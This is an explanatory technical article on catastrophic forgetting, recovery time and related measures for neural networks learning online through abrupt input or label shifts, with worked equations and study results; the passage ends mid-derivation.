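# Forgetting and recovery time when a network learning online meets an abrupt change in its inputs or labels

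## What happens when a network learning from a stream meets an abrupt change?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights until the function gives good answers. Engineers usually collect a data set, train the network on it many times over, and then freeze the weights. In online learning, examples instead arrive one after another in a stream, and the network answers each one and then immediately takes a training step. A network that learns this way can adapt to changes in the world, but it also tends to lose old skills quickly as it learns new ones. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and researchers have studied it since 1989.

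A network learning to classify handwritten digits might meet an abrupt change in its inputs, such as every image starting to arrive transposed (flipped along its diagonal), or in its labels, such as "zero" and "nine" being swapped. Its accuracy drops at once, then climbs again as it retrains. The recovery time is how long that climb takes. The network has forgotten whatever it could do before the change but can no longer do when that climb ends.

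### The online loop

*Addressing Loss of Plasticity and Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Elsayed and Mahmood, 2024) describes online learning as a strict sequence. At each step, the learner receives an input, makes a prediction, and only then sees the true label. The experimenter scores the prediction, and the learner updates its weights once from that example without storing it. The share of correct predictions is the online accuracy, called "prequential" accuracy in the data-stream literature.

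The terms "streaming" and "online" are used in slightly different ways. According to van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), "streaming" generally means that examples arrive one at a time, and "online" that the network sees each one only once. Some experiments use small batches instead. The loop also assumes that the true label arrives immediately, but in practice it often doesn't, as Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues point out in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026).

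The update itself is easiest to see in a small classifier. MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, holds 70,000 greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, so each input *x* is a list of 784 numbers. A network with one hidden layer turns that list into ten probabilities:

$$h = \sigma(W_1 x), \qquad p = \mathrm{softmax}(W_2 h)$$

Each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights, $W_1$ or $W_2$, and then applies a simple function. Here $\sigma$ replaces negative numbers with zero, and softmax turns ten scores into probabilities that add up to one. The list *h* holds the network's features, its internal description of the image. Let *y* be a list with a 1 in the place of the correct digit and 0 elsewhere. The loss, a single number for how bad the prediction was, is then minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct digit:

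$$L = -\sum_k y_k \ln p_k$$

The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a small distance the other way:

$$W \leftarrow W - \alpha \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial W}$$

The number $\alpha$ is the learning rate, or step size. For this network the two gradients are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_2} = (p-y)\,h^{\top}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial W_1} = \left[W_2^{\top}(p-y) \odot \sigma'(W_1x)\right]x^{\top}$$

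where $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The error $p-y$ appears in both. While the network is confident and right, the error is close to zero and the weights barely move. Now let the labels "zero" and "nine" change places. The network sees a zero and gives probability 0.98 to "zero" and 0.01 to "nine", as it should have done a moment earlier, but the correct answer is now "nine". The loss on that image goes from about 0.02 to about 4.6, and the entries of $p-y$ for the two labels become +0.98 and −0.99. The next update pushes down the score for "zero" and pushes up the score for "nine", and it changes both tables of weights in the process.

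### Changes in the inputs and changes in the labels

Cerqueira and colleagues describe a stream by a joint distribution, which gives the probability of each input-label pair. A change in that distribution has a start and an end. In an abrupt shift the two coincide, so one example comes from the old distribution and the next from the new one. In a gradual shift, the stream mixes examples from both distributions between the start and the end.

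The joint distribution of inputs and labels is the product of P(x), how often each input occurs, and P(y|x), how probable each label is given the input. *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis* (2021) calls a change in only P(x) "virtual drift" and a change in only P(y|x) "real concept drift".

Exchanging the labels of zeros and nines is a clean case of real drift, since the images are exactly what they were. Transposing the images is less clean than it looks. Researchers usually file it, with other rearrangements of the pixels, under changes in the inputs; Kumar, Marklund and Van Roy (2023), in *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization*, do so for permuted images. Taken literally, though, a rearrangement $\pi$ changes both factors. The label that used to go with image *x* now goes with $\pi(x)$, which gives

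$$P_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) = P_{\text{old}}(y \mid \pi^{-1}(x))$$

so a pattern of pixels that meant one digit before the shift could mean another afterwards. The thing that really stays fixed is the label of the object. A seven on its side is still a seven, and it is in this sense that an input shift leaves the labels alone.

The distinction matters in practice because only an input shift can be detected without labels. Cerqueira and colleagues compared 14 methods for detecting shifts on seven real data streams. One of them, ABCD(X), monitors only the inputs. Its average rank was 1.0, the best possible, when the experimenters abruptly reordered the input features, but 13.1 when they relabelled a class. A network learning online is in much the same position after a label swap, because the images don't change and the only evidence is that its confident predictions start to disagree with the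 labels.

Much of the literature uses "label shift" for a change in P(y), the frequency of each class. For example, a stream of digits might contain more nines than before, with the nines still labeled as nines. A change in which label belongs to which input is a different kind of shift.

### The streams that experiments use

*A Temporal Neural Network Architecture for Online Learning* (Smith, 2020) uses a stream of MNIST images with abrupt changes in both inputs and labels. The first 20,000 images are unaltered, and the next 20,000 are transposed. The last 30,000 are also transposed, but their odd and even labels are swapped, so that a 0 is labeled 1 and a 2 is labeled 3.

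Transposition is a mild change because neighbouring pixels stay together, strokes stay intact, and a round 0 looks much the same. Permuted MNIST is harsher. The experimenter draws one random reordering of the 784 pixel positions and applies it to every image, so each digit looks like noise, although the same noise pattern always corresponds to the same original picture. There are about 10^1930 possible reorderings, so new tasks are practically unlimited. In *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) show the network 60,000 permuted images one at a time, in a single pass, before the next permutation begins, for up to 800 permutations. The network is not told when the task switches. Elsayed and Mahmood change the permutation every 5,000 examples and expect the learner to overwrite its old features as soon as possible because they have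 become irrelevant.

Streams with label shifts differ in how many labels change. *Need is All You Need* (2022) swaps the labels of two randomly chosen classes out of ten. Despite its name, the "class label swap" of Cerqueira and colleagues changes one class's label to another without the reverse change, which can merge two classes into one. Elsayed and Mahmood shuffle all the labels every 2,500 examples, using image sets with 10, 47 and 100 classes. A random shuffle leaves an average of one class with its old label, however many classes there are. That is a tenth of the stream with ten classes but only a hundredth with a hundred, so streams with more classes change more at each shift. The old features remain usable in all of these streams, since the images still fall into the same groups and only the names of the groups change.

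When each image gets its own random label, the network has no rule to discover. Kumar and colleagues label 1,200 MNIST images this way, so two nearly identical sevens may carry different labels. *NeuMoSync* (2026) uses the same design for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, but also includes a version with a rule to discover, in which all images of a class receive the same new label. With labels for individual images, the network has to memorise, and on its first pass through the data it cannot do better than chance, because nothing about one image helps with the next. Kumar and colleagues therefore let the network go through the 1,200 images 400 times before they draw new labels. Their test is a sequence of abrupt shifts, but it is not online learning in the single-pass sense, and its recovery times are not comparable with those from permuted MNIST. It is nevertheless the most common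 test in research on loss of plasticity, according to *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026).

### Falling accuracy, forgetting and loss of plasticity

In Smith's stream the error rate jumped at both changes. It took between 3,000 and 10,000 further images to settle after the transposition, and between 4,000 and 12,000 after the switch of labels. The network was a spiking network, which learns by local rules rather than by the gradient update above. At the moment of each jump the network still had the weights it had one example earlier, so the jump itself was not forgetting. If the stream had gone straight back to upright digits with their original labels, the old accuracy would have returned.

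The network forgets during the recovery, as updates that suit the new data worsen its performance on the old data. Smith did not return to the upright digits, so the experiment measures recovery time but not forgetting.

In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed that training a network on a new task can severely damage its performance on an earlier one. Geoffrey Hinton and co-workers had speculated in 1986, as van de Ven and colleagues recount, that the many small weight changes needed for a new task might mostly cancel out in their effect on earlier ones. McCloskey and Cohen taught a small network 17 addition problems involving the number one, and then 17 involving the number two. After a single round of training on the twos, the network could no longer answer the ones properly. In a second experiment they copied a classic memory study in which people learn one list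 of word pairs and then a second list with the same cues and different answers. After an amount of practice on the second list that left people about half right on the first, the network answered almost nothing correctly from the first list. They called the loss "catastrophic" because it was so much worse than in humans. Roger Ratcliff found the same pattern in 1990 with recognition-memory tasks, in both small and larger networks, and adding hidden units did not help.

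These networks were large enough to hold both sets of facts. When McCloskey and Cohen mixed the two lists during training, the same network learned both. Van de Ven and colleagues present the contrast with sequential training as the basic demonstration that limited capacity does not cause catastrophic forgetting. There are weight settings that serve both tasks, but training on one task after the other fails to reach them or moves away from them. Later work by other groups, in 2013, found that the problem persists in modern deep networks.

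The comparison works only if the two tasks are compatible. In the word-list experiment, part of the input indicated which list was in force, but a plain label swap has no such cue. If half the zeros in a mixed stream are labeled "zero" and the other half "nine", no network can get more than half of them right. After such a swap, the network has to lose the old answer to learn the new one, so complete retention would be a failure to adapt. Permuting the pixels doesn't create this conflict, because scrambled digits look nothing like upright ones and one network could in principle classify both.

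A different kind of decline, which Dohare and colleagues call loss of plasticity, appears only over a long series of shifts. The network gets worse at learning new data, whether or not it remembers the old data.

### What an A, B, A stream reveals

An experimenter has to bring back the old data to find out what a network has kept. The simplest design trains the network on task A, then on task B, then on A again, which allows two measurements. Retention is the network's performance on A at the end of the B phase. Relearning is how quickly it learns A the second time, compared with the first. Psychologists have long called relearning "savings", and *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) notes that it helped qualify the early results on catastrophic interference, since a network that fails a test on old material may still relearn it quickly.

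Ashley, Ghiassian and Sutton (2021), in *Does the Adam Optimizer Exacerbate Catastrophic Forgetting?*, trained a network fully online on a stream that switched between two tasks. Task A used two classes of MNIST digits and task B used two others, so the switch changed which classes appeared but not how the digits looked or what their labels meant. Each phase ended when the network had held a running accuracy of 90% for five steps in a row. The study compared four versions of gradient descent, each at the learning rate that got it through the whole stream fastest. RMSProp, which scales the step for each weight by the recent size of its gradients, had by far the best retention, but plain gradient descent had the best relearning. Which method appears to forget least therefore depends on which of the two is measured.

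The gap is wider on the second data set, Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing). After task B, accuracy on task A was below 0.1% with all four methods, but they still differed in relearning, and plain gradient descent again did best. A score that far below chance suggests that the networks were assigning every image one of task B's two labels. That alone would bring retention to zero, even if most of the features useful for A had survived.

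A network that regains a skill does not necessarily learn it faster the second time. *Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks* (2026) reports training an electrical circuit, a much simpler system than a neural network, on task A, then B, then A again. The loss on A was 0.092 after the first phase, 0.343 after B, and 0.119 after the same amount of retraining on A. The circuit recovered most of the skill but ended slightly worse at A than it was after the first phase.

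How much this matters depends on whether A will come back. In *To Retain or to Adapt?*, Lanzillota, Samiei and colleagues (2026) compared a learner that trains on a mixture of all tasks so far with one that resets its weights at each change and trains only on the current task. Training on the mixture tends to work well when future tasks resemble past ones. When the change is permanent, the old data bias the learner towards outdated answers, and its running error can exceed that of the learner that resets. They limit the claim to performance on the stream itself, and accept that training on all tasks remains the right standard where memory matters for other reasons.

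## How are forgetting and recovery time measured in a stream?

As a network learns online, the experimenter records $c_t = 1$ if the network classifies example *t* correctly before training on it, and $c_t = 0$ otherwise. These values are enough to calculate how quickly the network recovers from a shift, but not how much it forgets.

### Online accuracy

Cumulative online accuracy is the share of correct predictions since the stream began:

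$$\bar c_t = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} c_i = \bar c_{t-1} + \frac{c_t - \bar c_{t-1}}{t}$$

The right-hand form shows why this average is a poor detector of shifts. Prediction number *t* can move it by at most 1/*t*, so after 60,000 examples a burst of 400 extra errors lowers it by less than one percentage point. Experimenters therefore often average over the last *w* predictions only, or over separate blocks of *n* examples, typically one block for each stretch between shifts:

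$$\bar c_t^{\,(w)} = \frac{1}{w}\sum_{i=t-w+1}^{t} c_i, \qquad \bar c_k^{\,\text{block}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=(k-1)n+1}^{kn} c_i$$

A fading factor does a similar job to a window without storing the last *w* results. The version in ADLStream's *PrequentialEvaluator*, part of a software library for data streams, keeps two running totals. Applied to correct predictions, it reads

$$S_t = c_t + \lambda S_{t-1}, \qquad N_t = 1 + \lambda N_{t-1}, \qquad \tilde c_t = S_t / N_t$$

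With $\lambda = 0.999$, a result 1,000 examples old counts about 37% as much as the newest one. Gama, Sebastião and Rodrigues (2013), in *On Evaluating Stream Learning Algorithms*, ran a standard change detector on three versions of the online error rate. They concluded that fast detection requires either a sliding window or a fading factor, and they preferred fading factors because they are faster and don't require storing past results.

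### Recovery time and lost predictions

Let *a*(*t*) be the probability that a learner classifies the *t*-th example after a shift correctly. The recovery time to a threshold $\theta$ is the first moment at which accuracy reaches it:

$$R(\theta) = \min\{\, t : a(t) \ge \theta \,\}$$

The number of lost predictions adds up the shortfall from a reference level $a^*$ over the first *T* examples:

$$L(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(a^* - a(t)\right)$$

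Recovery time doesn't measure how bad the predictions were before the learner reached the threshold, while the total of lost predictions includes every extra error. Theorists use a related measure called dynamic regret, which compares a learner's total loss with that of a comparator that may change over time. In *Recovery Analysis for Adaptive Learning from Non-stationary Data Streams*, Shaker and Hüllermeier proposed recovery analysis, a separate type of experiment for assessing how learners cope with changes in the data stream.

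These measures can disagree even when nobody has made a mistake. Take two imaginary learners that both fall to 10% accuracy at the shift:

$$a_A(t) = 0.95 - 0.85\,e^{-t/500}, \qquad a_B(t) = 0.88 - 0.78\,e^{-t/200}$$

Learner A's accuracy rises slowly towards 95%, while learner B's rises quickly towards 88% and so never reaches 90%. A reaches 90% when its gap from 95%, $0.85\,e^{-t/500}$, has shrunk to 0.05, which happens at $t = 500 \ln 17$, or about 1,417 examples. In total, A makes 0.85 × 500 = 425 fewer correct predictions than it would at a constant 95%.

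| Measure | Learner A | Learner B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples until 80% accuracy | 867 | 455 | B |
| Examples until 90% accuracy | 1,417 | never | A |
| Predictions lost against own final level | 425 | 156 | B |
| Predictions lost against 95%, over 60,000 examples | 425 | 4,356 | A |
| Mean accuracy over 2,500 examples | 0.78 | 0.82 | B |
| Mean accuracy over 60,000 examples | 0.94 | 0.88 | A |

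The two curves cross after about 1,240 examples, at an accuracy of 87.8%, so B is first to reach any threshold below that figure and A is first to reach any threshold above it. A takes longer to catch up in mean accuracy because it has to make up for its slow start. B has the better average in any block shorter than about 3,840 examples, and A in any longer one. Elsayed and Mahmood shuffle their labels every 2,500 examples, whereas Dohare and colleagues keep each permutation of the pixels for 60,000. Testing these two learners on both schedules would give opposite rankings, each correct for its own schedule. The threshold and the block length can therefore decide which method wins, and the sensible block length is the interval between shifts that the learner will face in use.

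Experiments record only whether each prediction was right, so *a*(*t*) has to be estimated by averaging over a window of *w* predictions, which gives a standard error of $\sqrt{a(1-a)/w}$. For B at its final 88%, a window of 100 has a standard error of 3.2 points, so the windowed accuracy is 90% or more about a third of the time. B would soon appear to have reached the 90% threshold, although its true accuracy never does. A window of 1,000 makes such false crossings much rarer, but it responds late. If A was at 95% before the shift, its accuracy over the last 1,000 predictions never drops below 58%, although its true accuracy fell to 10%, and it returns to 90% only after about 2,000 examples instead of 1,417. Recovery times from studies with different windows are therefore hard to compare. One partial remedy is to require that accuracy stay above the threshold for several steps in a row.

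Accuracy also treats a near miss and a confident blunder alike. Online codelength, which *Recent Advances of Foundation Language Models-based Continual Learning* (2024) lists among the measures of adaptation speed, adds up the loss on each example before the learner trains on it, with logarithms to base 2:

$$\ell(D) = \log_2 |Y| - \sum_{i=2}^{N} \log_2 p(y_i \mid x_i; \theta_{D_{i-1}})$$

Here |*Y*| is the number of labels and $\theta_{D_{i-1}}$ are the weights after training on the earlier examples. A lower total means faster adaptation. An example adds 6.6 bits to the total if the network gives probability 0.01 to the correct label, and 1.3 bits if it gives 0.4, although each may count as one error. The difference matters most just after a label swap, when a well-trained network gives high probability to the wrong label.

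### When the next label is easy to guess

All of these measures can mislead, because a learner can predict a label correctly without knowing anything about the input. In *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning*, Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues demonstrated this with a "blind classifier" that ignores the image and predicts the most common label among the last few examples. They ran it on two large collections of photographs in the order users had uploaded them. On CGLM, which has 10,788 landmarks as its classes, the blind classifier was right 50% of the time by repeating the previous label, while random guessing would score 0.01%. On CLOC, where the task is to work out where a photograph was taken, it scored 17%, against about 2% for guessing. It probably does this well because people upload several pictures of the same place in a row.

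Hammoud and colleagues designed a neural network method, OverAdapt, to exploit the same pattern. It keeps a pretrained network fixed and trains only the last layer, using only the newest images. Its online accuracy on CGLM was 82%, more than 30 points above the best published method they compared it with. At the end of the stream, its accuracy on test images from the whole stream was 5%. On CLOC, the two figures were 27% and 1%.

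Their remedy is near-future accuracy. Instead of testing the current network $f_t$ on the very next example, the experimenter skips *S* examples:

$$a_t = \mathbf{1}\{\, f_t(x_{t+1+S}) = y_{t+1+S} \,\}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. The running average of these results is the near-future accuracy, and *S* = 0 gives ordinary online accuracy. Hammoud and colleagues set *S* to the smallest gap at which the blind classifier does no better than chance, since a larger gap would needlessly test the network on data from further in the future. That gap was 256 examples for CGLM and 16,384 for CLOC. Under the new measure OverAdapt lost about 70 points on CGLM. Versions that trained on random samples of all past images hardly changed, and now came out ahead.

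Hammoud and colleagues conclude that methods which remember more also adapt better. Their streams favour that result because a landmark photographed last year may well appear again. The conclusion does not necessarily extend to permanent changes, where Lanzillota and colleagues found that old data can hinder learning. Hammoud and colleagues also call the correlations between neighbouring labels "spurious", which is open to dispute. If the next photograph tends to show the same place, a system that exploits this makes better predictions, even though it has learned little about the images.

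This problem doesn't affect most digit streams in this field, because the experimenter shuffles the examples and the last label carries no information about the next. But it can occur when a phase contains only some of the classes, as in Ashley, Ghiassian and Sutton's stream. A network that had learned only which two of the four classes were current would get half of its predictions right.

Near-future accuracy also delays the measured recovery from an abrupt shift by *S* examples, because the networks that predict the first *S* examples after the shift have seen no new data. Learner A would lose about 643 predictions instead of 425 with a gap of 256, and more than 14,000 with a gap of 16,384. Ordinary online accuracy is the better measure of recovery when labels are shuffled.

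### Retention and relearning

Write $\mathrm{acc}_{\text{old}}(f)$ for the accuracy of network *f* on a held-out set from before the shift. Retention and forgetting are then

$$\text{retention} = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{old}}(f_{\text{after new}}), \qquad \text{forgetting} = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{old}}(f_{\text{after old}}) - \mathrm{acc}_{\text{old}}(f_{\text{after new}})$$

Relearning is a ratio of the steps to mastery on the first and second visits to the old task:

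$$\text{relearning} = \frac{n_{\text{first}}}{n_{\text{second}}}$$

A value above 1 means that the network was faster the second time.

Ashley and colleagues compared these two measures with two others that need no return to an old task. Activation overlap is the similarity between the network's internal responses to two examples *a* and *b*. For *n* hidden units with activations $g_i$, they define it as

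$$s(a,b) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} g_i(a)\, g_i(b)$$

The idea, which goes back to Robert French in 1991, is that examples which use the same units will overwrite each other. Pairwise interference measures the overwriting directly. It is the change in the error *J* on example *a* caused by one training step on example *b*:

$$PI(\theta_t; a, b) = J(\theta_{t+1}; a) - J(\theta_t; a)$$

A positive value means that learning *b* has damaged *a*.

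The network for the image tasks had one hidden layer of 100 units. The experimenters also used two simulated control problems, in which a learner predicts how long a car or a double pendulum will take to reach its goal. They tested four optimizers (the rules that turn gradients into weight changes): plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD); SGD with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next; RMSProp; and Adam, which combines momentum with RMSProp's scaling. They chose a learning rate for each optimizer using 50 random seeds, then ran it with 500 new seeds. The table gives the average number of steps the network took to master the first pair of classes the first time and the second time, and the ratio of those averages.

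| Optimizer | Digits, first → second time | Ratio | Clothing, first → second time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 106 → 52 | 2.0 | 58 → 76 | 0.77 |
| RMSProp | 60 → 49 | 1.2 | 36 → 81 | 0.45 |
| SGD with momentum | 136 → 155 | 0.88 | 107 → 205 | 0.52 |
| Adam | 83 → 136 | 0.61 | 60 → 153 | 0.39 |

On the digits, RMSProp took fewer steps than plain SGD both times. SGD has the better relearning ratio because it was slow the first time, so the step counts are also needed to judge how soon a lost skill comes back. On the clothing images, all four optimizers took longer the second time, probably because the network began the later phase favoring the wrong pair of labels and had to unlearn them, whereas it began the first phase favoring none.

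The measures that need no second visit only partly agreed with these results. On the digits, SGD with momentum tied for the best activation overlap but tied for last on retention and pairwise interference. RMSProp had the best retention but the second-worst overlap, which counts against French's idea that overlap alone causes forgetting. In the car problem, plain SGD had the worst pairwise interference of the four, and Adam tied for the best. Ashley and colleagues recommend that studies of forgetting between tasks report both retention and relearning, and use pairwise interference where a second visit is impossible. They also advise against using Adam where forgetting is likely.

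Two studies from 2026 support the advice about measurement. Both found savings in relearning that measuring retention alone would have missed or understated, and both improved on the simple ratio. That ratio compares a trained network with a freshly initialised one, so it mixes memory of the old task with the general benefit or harm of any prior training. It is fairer to compare the trained network with one that had the same later training but was never trained on the old task.

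Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, made that comparison with speech recognition. They trained a network on German, switched it abruptly to French, and later returned it to German. About 4,000 updates after the switch, its German accuracy was 25.9%, close to the 25.4% it scored on scrambled audio. For that test they connected the part of the network that processes sound, which had kept changing, to the original German output part, so the low accuracy was not only due to French labels crowding out German ones. When returned to German, the network still needed 14.3% fewer steps to reach 70% accuracy than one that had learned only French, and 12.8% fewer than one that had gone from English to French, so most of the advantage came from having learned German. They tested the network every 100 steps and interpolated between the two nearest tests to estimate when it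 reached 70%.

*Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* applied a stricter control to a language model with 1.5 billion weights. The model learned invented facts, such as the "element" of a made-up creature, and then thousands of others. The control had seen the same names and answers, but never the link between them. Prior learning of the link reduced the updates needed to restore a fact by about 18% of the number needed to teach a new one, a saving of less than one update out of roughly four. The result comes from a single model, and the facts were only partly forgotten when relearning began.

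Recent evidence supports the advice about optimizers less clearly. Recent work on language models mostly compares AdamW, a variant of Adam, with Muon, an optimizer introduced in 2024, and the results conflict. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) reports more forgetting with Muon when all weights are trained. *Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (2026) puts the difference at 1.6 times in one small model and 2.1 times in another. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) finds that the two optimizers change the weights very differently but that neither forgets systematically more. In *Muon Can Outperform Dedicated Continual Learning Methods* (2026), all three Muon configurations beat all three AdamW ones on TRACE, a benchmark of successive language tasks. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026)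 shows that the optimizer used in pretraining matters too. These experiments confirm that the optimizer can affect forgetting, but they test fine-tuning rather than single-pass streams, so they don't settle which optimizer an online learner should use.

Plain SGD forgot least in the comparison of sharpness-aware methods, but those runs started from a clearly higher loss and had less performance to lose, so the paper treats them as not comparable. Differences in learning speed can also mislead. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) found that performance on old material dropped after about 200 to 1,000 steps with AdamW and after 3,000 to 6,000 with SGD, depending on the learning rate. A test at step 2,000 would have made SGD look as if it caused no forgetting. The 90% rule of Ashley and colleagues avoids this problem because every optimizer has learned the new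 task equally well before it is tested on the old one.

### Forgetting between the tests

Most studies test old tasks only when a new task ends, so they miss any accuracy that is lost and regained before then. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual Evaluation for Lifelong Learning*, tested after every update and found that accuracy on earlier tasks drops sharply when a new task begins, then partly or fully recovers. They named this pattern the stability gap and found it even in networks that use methods designed to prevent forgetting.

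They proposed measures of the worst moment. Minimum accuracy takes, for each earlier task *i*, the lowest accuracy at any time since the network finished learning it, and averages over the *k* − 1 earlier tasks:

$$\text{min-ACC}_k = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{i=1}^{k-1} \min_{n > t_i} \mathrm{acc}_i(f_n)$$

where $t_i$ is the update at which task *i* ended and *n* runs up to the present. Worst-case accuracy combines this with the accuracy on the current task:

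$$\text{WC-ACC}_t = \frac{1}{k}\,\mathrm{acc}_k(f_t) + \left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)\text{min-ACC}_k$$

Different tasks can reach their lowest accuracy at different times, so the usual average accuracy may never have fallen as low as this number, and it cannot fall below it. A third measure, windowed forgetting, is the largest fall in accuracy within any *w* consecutive tests, averaged over the tasks. It suits a stream with unannounced shifts because the experimenter does not need to know where one task ends and another begins.

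Their most relevant experiment used a single-pass stream of MNIST digits that introduced two new classes at a time. The network used replay, which mixes stored old examples into the training data. By the usual end-of-task measure of forgetting, accuracy fell by 5 points, but the largest drop within ten consecutive tests was nearly 40 points, and minimum accuracy was 51%. With CIFAR-10 photographs, the final average accuracy was 41.8%, although accuracy on every earlier task had fallen to zero at some point.

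Measured forgetting depends heavily on how often the network is tested. In a version of the digit stream with ten passes through each task, minimum accuracy was 73% with a test after every update and 91% with a test after every hundred updates. In *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings*, infrequent tests of a language model placed the deepest forgetting at step 250, but more frequent tests showed much deeper forgetting around step 100.

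Frequent testing can make forgetting look worse than it is, because the minimum of many noisy measurements is biased downwards. De Lange and colleagues report that with 100 test images per task, minimum accuracy on the digits was 69%, compared with 72% on the full test set, and windowed forgetting over 100 tests was 28 points, compared with 21. With 1,000 images, both figures were close to those for the full set. The bias is far too small to explain the stability gap.

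The gap grows with the size of an input shift. De Lange and colleagues trained a network with replay on three versions of MNIST, each rotated further than the last. When they increased the rotation between versions from 10 to 80 degrees, final average accuracy fell by 6.6 points, but minimum accuracy fell by 25 points, from 94% to 69%. A network without replay does not recover comparably. On the digit stream with ten passes, plain training lost 86 points on old tasks within ten tests and ended with almost no accuracy on them. For such a network, frequent testing mainly shows how little new data it takes to cause forgetting.

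They attribute the gap to the gradients. When the shift comes, the network already fits the old data well, so the error on replayed examples is close to zero and they barely affect the weights. The first updates therefore depend almost entirely on the new data. The replayed examples produce large gradients again only after those updates have damaged the old skill. Replay thus preserves old knowledge partly by making the network relearn what it has just lost.

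Later experiments found that the stability gap remains even when every old example is stored, and even when the distribution does not shift. In *The Expanding Scope of the Stability Gap*, Kamath, Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues trained a network on half of a data set and then on all of it, so the old data stayed available and the new data came from the same distribution. Accuracy still fell from 89% to 74% on CIFAR-10 and from 65% to 38% on CIFAR-100, and took around 3,500 to 4,500 updates to return consistently to its former level. There was no such drop along a straight line from the starting weights to the final weights, so a path without the drop existed, but gradient descent followed a different one.

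Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026), in *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, extended the finding from small image classifiers to networks that learn by trial and error. The tasks were three versions of a pole-balancing problem that differed only in the random rotation or reflection applied to the network's inputs, much as permuted MNIST scrambles pixels. They tested every 15 steps early in each task, with 50 seeds. For all four learning algorithms, performance on earlier versions dropped sharply after at least one switch, even though training continued on all versions so far. *Continual Learning via Self-Probe Gradients* (2026) reports a similar dip and partial recovery in a language model.

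The worst-case measures all assume that the old answers are still correct. After the labels "zero" and "nine" are swapped, this is true only for the other eight digits. An experimenter can test those eight separately after every update to measure how much accuracy the network loses on them as it relearns the two that changed.

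## Which layers have to change after transposed inputs, and which after swapped labels?

A network that classifies upright digits well could classify transposed digits equally well if its first-layer weights were rearranged to match the new pixel positions. After two labels are swapped, exchanging the output weights for those two classes is enough to restore the old accuracy. Neither fix requires training, and each changes only one layer, although gradient descent may change much more.

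### Repairs that need no training

Transposing a 28 by 28 image exchanges the pixel in row *i*, column *j* with the pixel in row *j*, column *i*. The 28 pixels on the diagonal stay put and the other 756 move. If *x* is the image as a list of 784 numbers, the transposed image is *Px*, where *P* is a fixed table of zeros and ones called a permutation matrix. Transposing twice restores the original image, so $PP = I$, where *I* is the identity matrix.

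Now replace the first-layer weights $W_1$ with $W_1P$. On a transposed image, the first layer then computes

$$(W_1P)(Px) = W_1x$$

which is exactly what it computed on the upright image before the shift. Every later layer receives its old input, so the network gives its old answers, including its old mistakes. An arbitrary permutation $\Pi$ does not undo itself, and the new weights are then $W_1\Pi^{-1}$. *Find the Lady* (2023) applies the same rule inside a network: reordering the neurons of one layer leaves the output unchanged if the next layer's weights move to match.

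A swap of the labels "zero" and "nine" can be repaired by exchanging the two rows of $W_2$ that produce their scores, along with the two biases, the constants that the network adds to those scores. The table counts the moves for a network with 784 inputs, 100 hidden units and 10 outputs, which has 79,400 weights.

| Shift | What moves | Weights moved | Share of all weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transposed images | 756 columns of $W_1$ | 75,600 | 95% |
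| Randomly permuted pixels | about 783 columns of $W_1$ | about 78,300 | 99% |
| Two swapped labels | 2 rows of $W_2$ | 200, and 2 biases | 0.25% |
| Odd and even labels exchanged, as in Smith's stream | 10 rows of $W_2$ | 1,000, and 10 biases | 1.3% |

Moving some of the first-layer weights has no effect in practice, because pixels near the edge are black in almost every image and a black pixel adds nothing to the layer's output.

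The first-layer repair makes the network respond to an upright digit as it used to respond to a transposed one, so its accuracy on upright digits falls to its earlier accuracy on transposed ones. The label repair only swaps the output scores for "zero" and "nine", so accuracy on the other eight digits doesn't change. Any accuracy that a real network loses on those eight digits while it relearns the swap is therefore avoidable.

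### Convolutional networks

A convolutional network slides small square filters over the image, using the same weights at every position. It has no separate weight for each pixel, so it cannot apply the first-layer repair above. A different repair works because transposing both the image and the filter transposes the result:

$$k^{\top} * x^{\top} = (k * x)^{\top}$$

When square input images are transposed, transposing the first layer's filters makes that layer produce transposed versions of its old outputs. Every later convolutional layer then needs transposed filters too. Transposing a 3 by 3 filter moves six of its nine weights. If the final layer has separate weights for each position, those weights also have to be reordered, but a network that averages over all positions before the final layer can skip this step. The repair also requires the network to treat rows and columns alike, for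 example in how it pads the edges.

In a fully connected network, changing the first layer is enough to undo a transposition of the inputs exactly, but in a convolutional network the exact repair involves every convolutional layer. A random permutation of the pixels generally has no exact repair of this kind in a convolutional network, because small shared filters cannot gather pixels scattered across the image. Swapped labels require changes only in the last layer in both kinds of network.

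### Why gradient descent need not find these repairs

Gradient descent makes small changes to all the weights and has no operation that exchanges two rows or columns. Take the earlier example of a zero that the network labels "zero" with probability 0.98, just after the correct label has become "nine". The error signal that reaches hidden unit *j* is approximately

$$0.98\,w_{\text{zero},j} - 0.99\,w_{\text{nine},j}$$

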